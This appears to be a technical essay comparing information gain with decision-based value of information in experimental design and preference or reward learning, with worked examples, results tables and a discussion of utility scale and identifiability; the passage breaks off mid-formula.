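Each further opinion adds a little less information than the one before, but the value for the decision starts flat and then climbs. The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz described this effect in 1984, and *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) explains it geometrically. When there are finitely many sensible actions, each is best over a whole region of possible beliefs. If the learner's beliefs are well inside one region, a weak answer shifts them too little to change which action is best. Radner and Stiglitz assumed finite numbers of possible truths and answers, and *Another look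 at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (2002) gives conditions under which the effect holds more generally. The exception is a learner who starts exactly undecided between two actions, which *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) notes is rare in real life.

If the learner can get only one opinion, zero is the correct score, because they would choose A whatever they heard, even though the opinion provides 0.077 bits. The score is wrong only for a learner who will hear more opinions. Suppose a friend will give a free second opinion anyway. The first opinion is then worth 0.026, because the two together can change the choice. *Free Information Acquisition* finds more generally that expecting free information later can lead people to acquire more now.

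Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, studied how this affects a learner who has a fixed budget of measurements and must pick the best of several alternatives. When many alternatives look identical at the start, it is often better to ignore some of them than to spread the measurements evenly. Suppose a traveller has to choose among twelve hotels whose quality varies with a standard deviation of 1, and can look up twelve ratings, each with noise of standard deviation 10. With one rating per hotel, the traveller's choice will on average be 0.162 better than a random one. With three ratings for each of four hotels and none for the rest, it will be 0.178 better.

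The knowledge gradient algorithm chooses the measurement with the highest value on its own, so it can learn poorly when single measurements are worth almost nothing. Frazier and Powell also proposed a variant, KG(*), that addresses this by scoring each measurement on the highest average value per measurement that repeating it could give. In the table, that average peaks at five opinions, so the question would score 0.0162 instead of 0. According to *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient*, Powell's guide to this research, the variant works well when the effect is strong.

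A learner who can adapt does better still, because they need a second opinion only if the first favours B. That happens 38% of the time, so they can get the whole 0.026 with an average of 1.38 opinions. Planning of this kind overcomes the objection in principle, because the flaw is in looking only one step ahead, not in caring about the decision. But the computation grows quickly as the learner plans further ahead. With 100 possible questions and two possible answers to each, the next five questions could go 320 billion ways.

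### The cost of finding the best action

The value of even a single question can be hard to compute. The formula averages over the possible answers, and for each answer it requires a search for the best action. A learner who considers 1,000 simulated answers, 100 actions and 1,000 possible values of θ has to evaluate the loss 100 million times to score one question. Using fewer simulations makes the learner overestimate the value of asking, because the action that looks best in a small sample looks good partly by luck. Even a worthless question can then appear useful.

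Information gain has this problem too. Rossa and colleagues point out that any reasonable measure of uncertainty is a nonlinear function of the posterior, so computing its expected reduction is also a nested calculation. But information gain doesn't require a search over actions, and researchers have put far more effort into approximating it.

Amortisation reduces the burden by doing most of the computation in advance. In *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making* (2024), Daolang Huang, Yujia Guo and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated problems so that it could quickly choose queries for real ones. They chose queries by how much the answer would improve the expected utility of the best later action. According to Rossa and colleagues, the method still approximates the distribution of outcomes and searches explicitly for the best action, and it handles only utilities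 that depend on predicted outcomes.

For some losses, a formula can replace the search. Huang and colleagues, a different group, proved this for weighted *Bregman divergences*. To build one, take a convex function φ and draw its tangent at the action a. The loss is the height of φ above that tangent at the true value z:

D(z, a) = φ(z) − φ(a) − φ′(a)(z − a)

With φ(z) = z², this is the squared error (z − a)². The best action under any such loss is the mean of z, and the lowest expected loss is

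E( φ(z) ) − φ( E(z) ),

which for squared error is the variance. With another choice of φ, applied to a list of class probabilities, it is Shannon entropy. The theorem also allows the learner to multiply the loss by a weight that depends on the truth. Suppose a river is equally likely to crest at 2 or 10 metres, and a town counts squared errors three times as heavily if the flood is the high one. The learner shifts the probabilities from 50/50 to 25/75 to reflect the weights. The best forecast is then the new mean, 8 metres. The expected loss is the new variance, 12, times the average weight, 2, or 24.

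This makes it practical to choose data for a wide range of prediction losses. Part of the difficulty remains, because the learner still has to average over possible answers and compute means under each posterior. The theorem also doesn't cover choices like the host's, since a nut dish and a safe dish can't be averaged. But when there are only a few options, the learner can compare them directly.

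### Training the questions and the action together

*Action-BED*, the method that Rossa and colleagues developed, removes the search for any loss. They replace the best action for each answer with a rule that turns answers into actions. If h is the full record of questions and answers, then

E( minₐ E( L(a, θ) | h ) ) = min over rules π of E( L(π(h), θ) ).

The two sides are equal because the best rule takes the best action after every record. The right-hand side has only one average, which a computer can estimate by simulating the whole process many times. Each simulation draws a value of θ from the prior, runs a series of queries and simulated answers, applies the rule and calculates the loss. One neural network chooses the queries and another chooses the final action, and training adjusts both to reduce this loss, without calculating a posterior. An imperfect rule can only raise the expected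 loss above the true minimum, so this method doesn't have the optimistic bias of a search over noisy estimates. Because the loss is measured after the whole series, the query network learns to include queries that are useful only in combination.

Rossa and colleagues tested the method in four simulated tasks. In one, the learner took 30 measurements to locate two hidden sources of a signal. In two others, it pushed a single or double pendulum to infer physical properties such as its masses and lengths. In the last, it identified a handwritten digit after seeing five small patches of the image. The main competing methods, DAD and ALINE, are networks trained to choose queries by information gain. The researchers then gave each competing method its own action network, trained on the final loss. Lower figures are better throughout.

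| Task and error measure | Action-BED | DAD | ALINE | Random queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sources, squared error (× 10⁻²) | 0.55 | 5.6 | 0.21 | 22.4 |
| Single pendulum, squared error (× 10⁻³) | 6.0 | 7.2 | 23.5 | 29.0 |
| Double pendulum, squared error (× 10⁻⁴) | 1.1 | 2.1 | 11.2 | 20.0 |
| Digits, wrong answers on new images (%) | 2.6 | 18.2 | 8.4 | 28.6 |

The comparison with DAD on the two-source task is the best evidence here for the decision-based school. DAD gathered more information, with an estimated lower bound of 12.9 against 11.6, but had ten times the squared error for about the same computing time. On the double pendulum, it again scored higher on information but had nearly twice the error. Rossa and colleagues also used the same posterior-based procedure to make decisions from each method's data on the source task, and the ranking stayed the same. So at least part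 of the advantage came from the questions rather than from a better-trained action network.

Other results show how much depends on the training. ALINE, which pursues information, located the sources most accurately, though it took about 2.5 times as long to train. When Rossa and colleagues trained Action-BED on a loss that rewards extra precision even when errors are already small, it gathered more information about the sources than either rival, with a lower bound of 17.1 against 14.8 for ALINE and 12.9 for DAD. The rivals evidently fell some way short of maximising information, so their larger errors can't be due entirely to having the wrong aim.

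The digit results need even more careful interpretation, because Action-BED's loss in that task was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct digit, and minimising this is equivalent to maximising information about the digit. DAD was trained to maximise information about the whole image. Another method, iDAD, was trained to maximise information about the digit and got 4.9% of digits wrong. Most of the gap between DAD and Action-BED therefore disappears when the information-based method targets the digit, and the rest is probably because Action-BED is easier to train. Action-BED took 9 minutes to train, iDAD 12 and DAD 53.

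Training for one loss can also make results worse on another. For the single pendulum, Rossa and colleagues trained one version on a squared error that gave more weight to some of the unknowns. It had the lowest weighted error, 0.0035 against DAD's 0.0044, but its ordinary squared error was 0.0098, worse than DAD's 0.0072. The two networks also depend on each other, and the results get much worse if the action network from one run uses data collected by another.

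### Directions that do not matter

A learner may also gain from knowing which preferences it can leave uncertain. Suppose a traveller's preferences are weights on price, comfort and legroom, and every available flight has the same legroom. Asking about legroom would tell the learner more about the weights, but no answer could change which flight the traveller should book.

Go, Qian and Yoon (2026), in *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty*, proved a version of this for decisions with safety limits. Their learner adjusts a query gradually, following the slope of the expected cost of the final decision. If the limits depend only on certain linear combinations of the parameters, uncertainty in all other directions contributes nothing to that slope. A query that reduces uncertainty only in those other directions will not improve the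 learner's objective, however much information it gains. Besides the linear structure, the proof assumes a convex decision problem, in which any local optimum is also a global one.

In the simplest example, a single sensor locates a source on a square, but the decision depends only on the source's vertical position. Information gain is highest with the sensor at the centre. The error in the vertical position is almost equally low along a broad horizontal band, so an engineer who can't put the sensor in the centre has many other places to choose from.

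Go and colleagues found a similarly wide range of good measurement times in two simulations where the linear condition no longer holds. In the first, a health authority can count infections on one day of an epidemic before setting quarantine rates. Information gain is highest on day 5, but the expected economic cost is lowest, and fairly flat, from about day 7 to day 11. In the second, a doctor can take one blood sample before choosing a dose. Information gain is highest at hour 17, and the doses needed are close to the minimum anywhere between hours 15 and 23, with the lowest at around hour 22 or 23. A health authority that maximised information gain would therefore measure too early, while a doctor who did so would lose little, because hour 17 is within the good range.

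## How far the two criteria are the same

The statistician Morris DeGroot showed in 1962 that maximising information and maximising value can both be seen as reducing uncertainty, measured in different ways. This applies even to the host who maximises value, who seems to be measuring how well the dinner goes. The loss determines how uncertainty is measured, so on this view the two schools disagree about which loss to use.

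### Every loss has its own entropy

DeGroot (1962), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, kept the structure of Lindley's formula but allowed measures of uncertainty other than Shannon's entropy. He expected a scientist to pick one according to how they would use the knowledge. If the scientist can list the possible actions and their losses, the measure is

H_L(p) = minₐ E( L(a, θ) ),

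where the average is over the beliefs p. This is the *generalised entropy* of the loss L. It is the expected loss of somebody who has to act on p and acts as well as possible.

Take the host's choice of dish, and count losses relative to the best dish for the guest. Serving nuts to an allergic guest costs 100, and withholding them from anyone else costs 10. If the chance of an allergy is p, then

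H_L(p) = min( 100p, 10(1 − p) ).

On a graph this is a lopsided triangle with its peak at p = 1/11, whereas Shannon's entropy is a symmetrical dome. The triangle's height at each p is the value of a truthful answer about the allergy, because the answer leaves no uncertainty.

The formula for the Bayes risk already contains this quantity. Its inner minimum is the generalised entropy of the posterior, so

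VOI(q) = H_L(prior) − E( H_L(posterior) ).

This is the formula for expected information gain with a different entropy. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) works out the entropies of several common losses, building on a 1998 paper by Dawid.

| The learner's task | Loss | Generalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Report a distribution g | −log g(θ) | Shannon entropy |
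| Report a distribution g | Brier score | 1 minus the sum of squared probabilities |
| Estimate a number | Squared error | Variance |
| Name the true value | 0 if right, 1 if wrong | 1 minus the largest probability |

The logarithmic row is Bernardo's reporting problem. Grünwald and Dawid mention that it also applies to two practical decisions, data compression and Kelly gambling. A Kelly gambler spreads all their money over the horses in a race to maximise its long-run growth. If they put a fraction g(θ) on the winner at odds o(θ), the logarithm of their wealth grows by log g(θ) + log o(θ). A tip that carries 1 bit therefore lets them double their money one extra time per race on average, whatever the odds.

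It is reasonable to call H_L a measure of uncertainty because it meets DeGroot's main requirement, that no experiment should raise it on average. For a fixed action, the expected loss plotted against p is a straight line. H_L follows the lowest of these lines at each p, so it is *concave*, meaning it can only bend downwards. The average height of a concave curve at several points is never more than its height at their average. The posteriors average to the prior, so the average of H_L over the posteriors is never more than H_L at the prior.

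DeGroot, in *Changes in Utility as Information*, argued that a learner should value an answer by comparing the new best action with the one they would otherwise have taken, judging both by the new beliefs. No answer then has a negative value, even if it raises the entropy. The host, who would have served the safe dish anyway, gains from hearing "no" and loses nothing by hearing "yes". DeGroot also corrected a claim that only Shannon's measure adds up over a series of questions. For any loss, the value of asking two questions is the value of the first plus the expected value of the second after hearing the first answer.

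### From an entropy back to a loss

We can also start with a measure of uncertainty and find a loss that fits it. Grünwald and Dawid draw a concave curve H over the possible beliefs and ask the learner to report a distribution q. The learner's loss is the height of the tangent at q, measured at the point where the true answer has probability 1. For a yes-or-no unknown with H(p) = 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of yes, the loss is 2(1 − q)² if the answer is yes and 2q² if it is no, which is the Brier score. If the learner believes p, their expected loss is the tangent's height at p. A tangent never falls below a concave curve, so the learner does best by reporting q = p, and their expected loss is then H(p).

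*Uncertainty functionals revisited* (Bect and Zhu, 2026) proves that every non-negative concave measure comes from some loss when θ has finitely many possible values, provided that some losses can be infinite. DeGroot had described choosing a curve for measuring information as "tantamount to the choice of a utility function".

If θ can take infinitely many values, a concave measure may not even meet DeGroot's requirement. Bect and Zhu give an example that adds up p(1 − p) over the individual values with positive probability. Suppose a learner's beliefs about a number are spread smoothly and symmetrically around zero. No single value has positive probability, so the measure is 0. The learner then finds out the number's size but not its sign. Two values now have probability 1/2 each, so the measure rises to 1/2, whatever the size is. No loss can produce such a measure. It is still an open question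 whether every measure that meets the requirement comes from a loss in the infinite case. A learner who starts from a non-negative loss avoids the problem, because the loss's generalised entropy never rises on average.

Rossa and colleagues proved an equivalence theorem for whole questioning strategies, in which each question can depend on earlier answers. Under some technical conditions, a strategy that minimises the expected loss of the final decision also minimises the expected uncertainty of the final beliefs, as measured by a proper score derived from that loss. Conversely, a strategy that minimises expected uncertainty under any proper score is optimal for at least one loss.

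We can turn a loss into a score by asking the learner to report a distribution, then scoring the report by the loss from the action that would be best if the report were right. A host who reports a 2% chance of an allergy and one who reports 8% would both serve nuts, so each has a loss of 100 if the guest is allergic and 0 otherwise. The score is proper, but not strictly proper, because a host who believes the chance is 8% has the same expected loss if they report 2%.

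The theorem doesn't determine which loss to choose. Rossa and colleagues start from Savage's axioms of rational choice, which imply that a rational person has a loss, but that person may not be able to write it down. The theorem is equally compatible with using the logarithmic loss as a default and with writing out a loss for each decision, so the argument for either approach has to be based on how much the learner knows about the decision.

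A learner may not need to know the full loss, because many losses have the same entropy. For example, if the host considers a third dish that would not be the best choice under any beliefs, the list of losses gets longer, but the entropy and the best question stay the same.

### Questions that are better for everyone

When one query is better than another by Blackwell's standard, it is at least as useful for every decision, so the loss doesn't matter. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, took that standard from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman.

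The theory's test for this is called *garbling*. Query A dominates query B if someone who doesn't know θ could simulate an answer to B by adding random noise to the answer to A. The simulated answers must have the same probabilities as real ones for every value of θ. Suppose one friend gives the right advice 90% of the time and another 70% of the time. If we reverse the better friend's advice at random one time in four, it is right with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. The better friend's advice is therefore at least as useful as the other friend's for any decision.

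Blackwell's theorem includes the converse. If A is at least as good as B for every prior and every loss, then B is a garbling of A. Iqbal and Rainforth give this version for a θ with finitely many values and bounded losses. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed an earlier restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that when A dominates B, A also reduces expected uncertainty at least as much as B under every concave measure. Information gain and value of information therefore never rank such a pair in opposite orders, although either may score A and B equally. The guarantee assumes that the learner takes the Bayes act, and it can fail when someone else decides by another rule.

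Most pairs of queries are not ordered this way. Suppose the host can't ask the guest but can use one of two allergy tests. A screening test never misses an allergy but wrongly flags 30% of the guests who don't have one. A confirmation test never flags anyone wrongly but misses half of all allergies. Only a negative screening result proves that a guest has no allergy, and only a positive confirmation result proves that a guest has one. Adding noise to either test's result can't produce the certainty that the other provides, so neither test dominates the other.

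The better test depends on the decision. The host still thinks there is a 10% chance of an allergy. A doctor with the same beliefs is considering a treatment that is worth 10 to someone with the allergy and −100 to anyone else.

| Test | Information gain (bits) | Value to the host | Value to the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 0.158 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Confirmation | 0.186 | 4 | 0.5 |

The host mainly needs to rule out an allergy, while the doctor needs to confirm one. Ranking the tests by information gain picks the right test for the doctor but the wrong one for the host. A truthful answer from the guest would dominate both tests, since each test is a noisy version of that answer.

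Blackwell's order limits which measures of information are reasonable, but leaves many to choose from. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, requires only that a measure assign each experiment a number, assign zero to an experiment that reveals nothing, and never score an experiment lower than one it dominates. These rules also allow measures based on the worst case over θ, which need not equal the expected reduction in any measure of uncertainty. DeGroot's way of uniting the two schools therefore doesn't cover every sensible way to choose a question.

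### An upper limit on value

Information gain does set an upper limit on the value of a question. If every loss is between 0 and 1, then

VOI(q) ≤ √( EIG(q) / 2 ),

where the information is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. One bit is 0.693 nats.

To see why, take one possible answer y, and let a_y be the Bayes act after hearing it. The learner could have chosen a_y without asking, so the lowest expected loss before the question is no more than the prior expected loss of a_y. The answer therefore reduces the lowest expected loss by at most

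E( L(a_y, θ) ) − E( L(a_y, θ) | y ).

This difference arises only because the learner's beliefs have changed. Since the losses are between 0 and 1, the difference cannot exceed the *total variation distance* between the prior and the posterior, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average of log(posterior/prior) under the posterior.

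The last step is to average over the answers. The average divergence from prior to posterior is the expected information gain, as Bect and Zhu note in discussing Lindley's measure. The average of the divergences' square roots is at most the square root of the average divergence, which gives the limit.

The limit can be very close to the true value. When the guest answers the drink question with Bradley–Terry noise, the question gives 0.111 nats of information, and its actual value is 0.231, compared with a limit of 0.236. For a yes-or-no choice with equal stakes and an even prior, the value gets even closer to the limit as the answers get noisier, so no smaller constant in the limit would work in general.

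A question that carries little information therefore can't be worth much relative to the largest possible loss. To be worth a tenth of that loss, it must carry at least 0.02 nats, or about 0.03 bits. This could save a learner some work, because a learner that has found a question worth a fifth of that loss can discard every question that carries less than 0.08 nats without working out its value.

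The limit rises in proportion to the range of losses. The loss from a wrong dish can be as high as 100, so the limit for the truthful allergy question is about 40, although its value is only 9. The limit for the drink question is 0.59. The host therefore had no reason to reject the allergy question just because it gave fewer bits.

There is no corresponding lower limit. If all birthdays are equally likely, asking a guest for their birthday provides about 8.5 bits of information but does not help a host choose a dish.

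### Two designs for a linear model

The two criteria have exact formulas in a linear model. Suppose the answers are

y = Xw + noise,

where w is a list of unknown weights, each row of X describes one question, and the noise is normal with a known variance σ². If the prior for w is normal with covariance matrix S₀, the posterior is normal with covariance matrix

S = ( S₀⁻¹ + XᵀX / σ² )⁻¹.

S depends on the questions but not on the answers, so the learner can calculate it before asking anything.

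The entropy of a normal distribution is ½ log det S plus a constant. Hence

EIG = ½ log( det S₀ / det S ),

and the learner gains the most information by making det S as small as possible. This is the same as maximising the determinant of S⁻¹, the information matrix including the prior, so the result is a D-optimal design. Geometrically, the design minimises the volume of the region in which the weights probably lie.

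Now suppose the learner has to estimate the weights, and an estimate a has the loss

L(a, w) = (a − w)ᵀ W (a − w).

The matrix W determines how heavily the loss weights an error in each direction. The Bayes act is the posterior mean, so the errors average zero and have covariance S. The expected loss is therefore the *trace* of WS (the sum of its diagonal entries). Minimising it gives a weighted-trace design, which is the A-optimal design when W is the identity matrix.

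Suppose a learner has ten questions to find out how much a traveller would pay to shorten a flight by an hour and to get an extra notch of legroom. The two amounts are independent, each with a prior variance of 1, and each answer measures one of them directly, with a noise variance of 1. If n₁ questions are about time and n₂ are about legroom, the posterior variances are 1/(1 + n₁) and 1/(1 + n₂). The D-optimal design maximises (1 + n₁)(1 + n₂), so the learner asks five questions about each.

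But suppose half of the traveller's future choices are between flights that differ by three hours, and the other half are between flights that differ by one notch of legroom. An error in the hourly price is then tripled when the learner predicts how much more the traveller would pay for the shorter flight, and its square counts nine times. The learner should minimise

9/(1 + n₁) + 1/(1 + n₂),

and does so by asking eight questions about time and two about legroom. The total is 1.33, compared with 1.67 for the even split, so the D-optimal design has a 25% higher expected loss.

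The criteria differ because information is measured on a logarithmic scale, so the gain depends on the proportion by which variance falls. Halving the variance of the legroom estimate gains as much information as halving the variance of the hourly price, even though the second matters more for the traveller's choices. With a single unknown weight, both criteria always select the question that leaves the smaller variance. They also agree if one design dominates another. Ginebra cites a 1974 proof by Hansen and Torgersen that, when the noise variance is known, one design dominates another exactly when it provides at least as much information in every direction. For example, eight questions about time and two about legroom dominate seven about time and two about legroom, but not five of each.

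Like information gain in general, the D-optimal design does not depend on the units, whereas W does. Ginebra accepts that this kind of invariance can be useful, but says it loses its appeal when the parameters have a definite physical meaning. In this example they do, since the traveller pays for hours and legroom, and the learner knows how much the flights differ in each.

### Changing what the information is about

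An intermediate position is to keep the logarithm but measure information about something closer to the decision. In 2023 Bickford Smith and colleagues proposed the *expected predictive information gain*, or EPIG, which measures how much a query reduces uncertainty about a future outcome y*:

EPIG(q) = H(y*) − E( H(y* | y, q) ).

A learner who will have to predict many outcomes averages this over the ones they expect to face. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) treats EPIG as the criterion for a learner who will report a prediction and receive a logarithmic score for it.

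In the flight example, let y* be what the traveller will say a future choice is worth to them, with the same noise as before. A learner that maximises EPIG then asks seven questions about time and three about legroom. The expected loss is 1.375, only 3% above the minimum. EPIG accounts for how much the flights differ, which is most of what matters here, and the learner doesn't need to specify W.

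Information about parameters can also be a poor guide to when to stop asking. Suppose a learner estimates an average from repeated measurements, with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1. A hundred measurements give 3.3 bits about the average but only 0.49 bits about the next measurement. A million would still give less than 0.5 bits about the next measurement, because its noise would remain even if the learner knew the average exactly. More generally, *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (2011) reports that when observations are independent given the parameter, the gap between the two kinds of information grows rapidly with the sample size.

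EPIG is still a nested calculation, and approximating it can break the identities behind the formula. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* gives an example in linear regression, using a common approximation to the posterior. The model's expected prediction after the next observation differs from its current prediction, whereas the two would be equal under exact Bayesian updating. As a result, three versions of EPIG that should be equal give different values.

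A learner can seek information only about which action is best, as entropy search does in Bayesian optimization. This excludes questions about the guest's birthday. But this criterion still ignores how much a wrong choice matters, so a host who wants information about the best combination of drink and dish will still ask about the drink.

It can even give a valuable question a score of zero. Suppose a traveller has to choose between hotels A and B, and four cases are equally likely: A is better by 10, A is better by 1, B is better by 10, or B is better by 1. Without more information, either choice has an expected regret of 2.75. A friend offers to say whether the truth is in the pair "A by 10 or B by 1" or the pair "A by 1 or B by 10". Whatever the friend says, each hotel still has a 50% chance of being better, so the answer gives no information about the best action. Yet the traveller can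 now choose the hotel that might be better by 10, which reduces the expected regret to 0.5. The square-root limit does not apply to this target, because the limit requires information about everything that affects the losses, including how much better one hotel is than the other.

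## When the unknown is a person's own utility function

The host in the dinner example had to decide how bad an allergic reaction would be before comparing the two questions. Nobody had to make a similar judgment in the hotel example, because the learner didn't know how much the traveller would like each hotel, and those preferences also determine how bad a wrong choice would be.

When the unknown is a person's utility function u, the learner can use *regret* as the decision loss:

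L(a, u) = u(a*) − u(a),

where a* is the best action for somebody with utility u. Every candidate utility function comes with its own losses, so the designer doesn't have to write them down separately. This weakens the argument that nobody can state the loss in advance. A designer who has no idea how much a traveller minds delays can leave the questions to find out.

Minimising expected regret is the same as maximising expected utility, because u(a*) does not depend on what the learner does. Its average is the same with or without a question, so it cancels out of the value of information.

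The designer still has to supply the rest of the problem. The action a* is only the best of those on the designer's list. If actions have uncertain results, the designer also needs a model of the environment. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write this out for agents that act over many steps. The utility function is then a *reward function* r, which scores each step, and the learner chooses a *policy* π, a rule for what to do in each situation. The loss is

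L(π, r) = J*(r, p) − J(π, r, p),

where J(π, r, p) is the total reward that the policy can expect in environment p, and J* is the highest total that any policy can expect there. The same policy can have no regret in one environment and a lot in another.

Finding J* requires a planner that can work out the best behaviour for every candidate reward function. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) regard this requirement as a practical obstacle to choosing questions by regret. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) encountered the problem in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*. Their planner for a simulated self-driving car sometimes failed to return the best path, so they also searched a set of paths sampled in advance.

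### A question's value depends on the scale

The designer must also put the candidate utility functions on a common scale. Suppose a learner must give someone one of three gifts, A, B or C, and each is equally likely to be the person's favourite. The favourite is worth 1 to them and the others are worth 0, so if the learner doesn't ask, any gift has an expected utility of 1/3.

If the learner asks "Is A your favourite?", the answer is yes one time in three, and the learner then gives A. Otherwise the learner guesses between B and C and is right half the time. The expected utility is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, so the question is worth 1/3. By symmetry, "Is C your favourite?" is also worth 1/3.

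If we divide the utilities of people who like C by ten, they still prefer C and give the same truthful answers as before. The question about A is still worth 1/3, because after a "no" the learner can give B. But a "yes" to the question about C now leads to a gift worth only 0.1, so the expected utility after that question is 1/3 × 0.1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 11/30, an improvement of 1/30.

| Question | Information gain (bits) | Value on equal scales | Value after dividing C's fans by ten |
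|---|---|---|---|
| "Is A your favourite?" | 0.918 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| "Is C your favourite?" | 0.918 | 1/3 | 1/30 |

The learner cannot work out from truthful answers which of the two value columns is right. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (2013) explains that u and cu + b describe the same preferences for any positive c, even when the person chooses between gambles. Replacing u with cu + b multiplies regret by c, while the constant b cancels out.

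*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* points out that utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that Alice's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as Bob's for beer over vodka. Likewise, a learner with two hypotheses about one person's utility function cannot tell from the functions alone whether a preference is stronger under one than under the other. Boutilier (2003) warned that decisions based on an average over candidate utility functions are sensitive to how each function is represented.

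Information gain avoids the problem of scale when the learner chooses between these two questions, but the problem returns when the learner chooses a gift. Suppose the learner asks "Is B your favourite?" and hears "no". On equal scales, A and C are equally good choices. After the division by ten, A is clearly better. Minimising the worst possible regret instead of the average doesn't help, because after the division the worst regret is 0.1 for giving A and 1 for giving C. A learner can do without a common scale only if it keeps asking until one favourite remains.

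### Ways to fix the scale

*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) follows the usual convention of giving the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. A *standard gamble* measures the utilities of the outcomes in between. If a traveller is indifferent between taking the train and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best trip and a 30% chance of the worst, the train has a utility of 0.7.

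This convention assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally under every hypothesis. It rules out dividing some people's utilities by ten, but it makes the result depend on which outcomes the designer lists. Suppose the designer adds a fourth gift, D, a box of nuts. It is worth 0 to people who like A or B, but −9 to people who like C, because they are allergic. The utilities of people who like C now run from −9 to 1, so rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 shrinks the gap between C and A to 0.1. The question about C is again worth only 1/30, although the learner would never give anyone D.

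*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* recommends giving all utility functions the same variance instead, so that each has equal influence. With four equally weighted gifts, the gap between C and A for people who like C is then about 0.11 of the gap between favourite and non-favourite for everyone else, so the box of nuts has nearly the same effect.

When utility is a weighted sum of features, designers usually restrict the weights. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses two versions, one where the weights sum to 1 and one where their squares do. Both can describe the same preferences, but they can assign them different stakes. Someone who cares only about price has weights of 1 and 0 in both. Someone who cares equally about price and speed has weights of 0.5 and 0.5 in the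 first version and 0.71 and 0.71 in the second, which makes their regrets 41% larger. If designers only set an upper and lower bound for each weight, the scale can still vary within those bounds, so the prior determines how likely large stakes are.

Wilde and colleagues make regret independent of the scale of the costs by defining it as a ratio, the cost of the chosen path divided by the cost of the best one. Multiplying every cost by ten leaves the ratio unchanged, but adding the same cost to every path changes it. A path that costs 20 when the best costs 10 has a ratio of 2. If both also include an unavoidable stretch of road that costs 90, the ratio falls to 1.1. The designer therefore doesn't have to choose a unit of cost, but does have to decide what counts as zero cost.

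The Bradley–Terry model offers a different solution, because it lets us infer the scale of a person's utilities from how often they make mistakes. Someone who values C above A by 1 chooses C 73% of the time, while someone who values it above A by only 0.1 chooses it 52% of the time. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that noisy comparisons can therefore reveal more than perfectly consistent ones, although this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

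Under this model, dividing someone's utilities by ten does change their answers, so information gain also depends on the scale. Asking for a choice between A and C gives the learner 0.107 bits on equal scales but 0.040 bits after the division. Asking for a choice between A and B gives 0.107 bits in both cases.

People's answers determine only the ratio of their utility to the noise in their choices, and *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) measures the accuracy of its estimates by that ratio. Because the model assumes that people make more mistakes only when they care less, it can't distinguish someone who answers in a hurry from someone who hardly cares. A learner that maximises value will then underestimate what the hurried person stands to lose.

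None of these conventions can be right for everyone, so a designer should check whether another reasonable convention would change which question is best. Sometimes the best question is the same under every convention. For example, asking "Which is your favourite?" is at least as good, by Blackwell's standard, as either yes-or-no question on any scale.

### Reward functions that no answer can tell apart

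The unknown scale is one case of *partial identifiability*, where several reward functions fit the person's answers equally well, however many answers the learner collects. *Potential shaping* is another. Suppose a designer gives a robot 5 extra points whenever it enters the kitchen and takes away 5 whenever it leaves. If later points count as much as earlier ones, every trip that starts and ends outside the kitchen has the same total as before, so the owner would compare these trips in the same way and the best one would not change.

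Skalse and colleagues give a general test for whether such ambiguity matters. The data are good enough for a given use if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also give the same result in that use. Most kinds of data pass this test when the aim is to find an optimal policy in the environment where the learner collected them. Noiseless comparisons are an exception, because a person's ranking of three outcomes doesn't show whether they would take the middle one over an even gamble between the other two. That preference may affect which policy is best for a robot whose actions have uncertain results.

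Even comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise can leave out information the robot needs. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) considers tasks that end when the robot succeeds or fails. If people compare clips of equal length, adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change their answers, because both clips gain the same amount. But a robot that loses a point per step should finish quickly, while one that gains a point per step may do best to delay finishing. Comparisons of equally long clips can't show which reward is right, so the designer has to offer clips of different lengths for either criterion to find a question that helps settle this.

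### The same behaviour here, different behaviour elsewhere

A learner may be able to tell two reward functions apart but gain nothing from doing so, just as it gains nothing from asking about legroom when every flight has the same amount. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that collects food for someone and has time for only four moves. It can ask the person to rate a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. The two routes that might be best both pass the cherry, and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs only the ratings of the apple and the corn.

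Suppose each food is equally likely to be worth 1 or 3 to the person, independently of the others, and the two routes differ only in that one collects the apple and the other collects the corn. Each rating gives 1 bit of information. The cherry's rating is worth nothing because it doesn't affect which route is better, but the apple's is worth 0.5 because the robot can collect the apple if it is worth 3 and the corn otherwise.

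But suppose there is a 30% chance that the robot will later work in a second kitchen, where it can reach either the cherry or the pear. The cherry's rating is worth 0.5 there, so it is worth 0.15 today. In general, if the learner can choose its behaviour separately in each environment e, then

VOI(q) = Σ n(e) × VOI(q, e),

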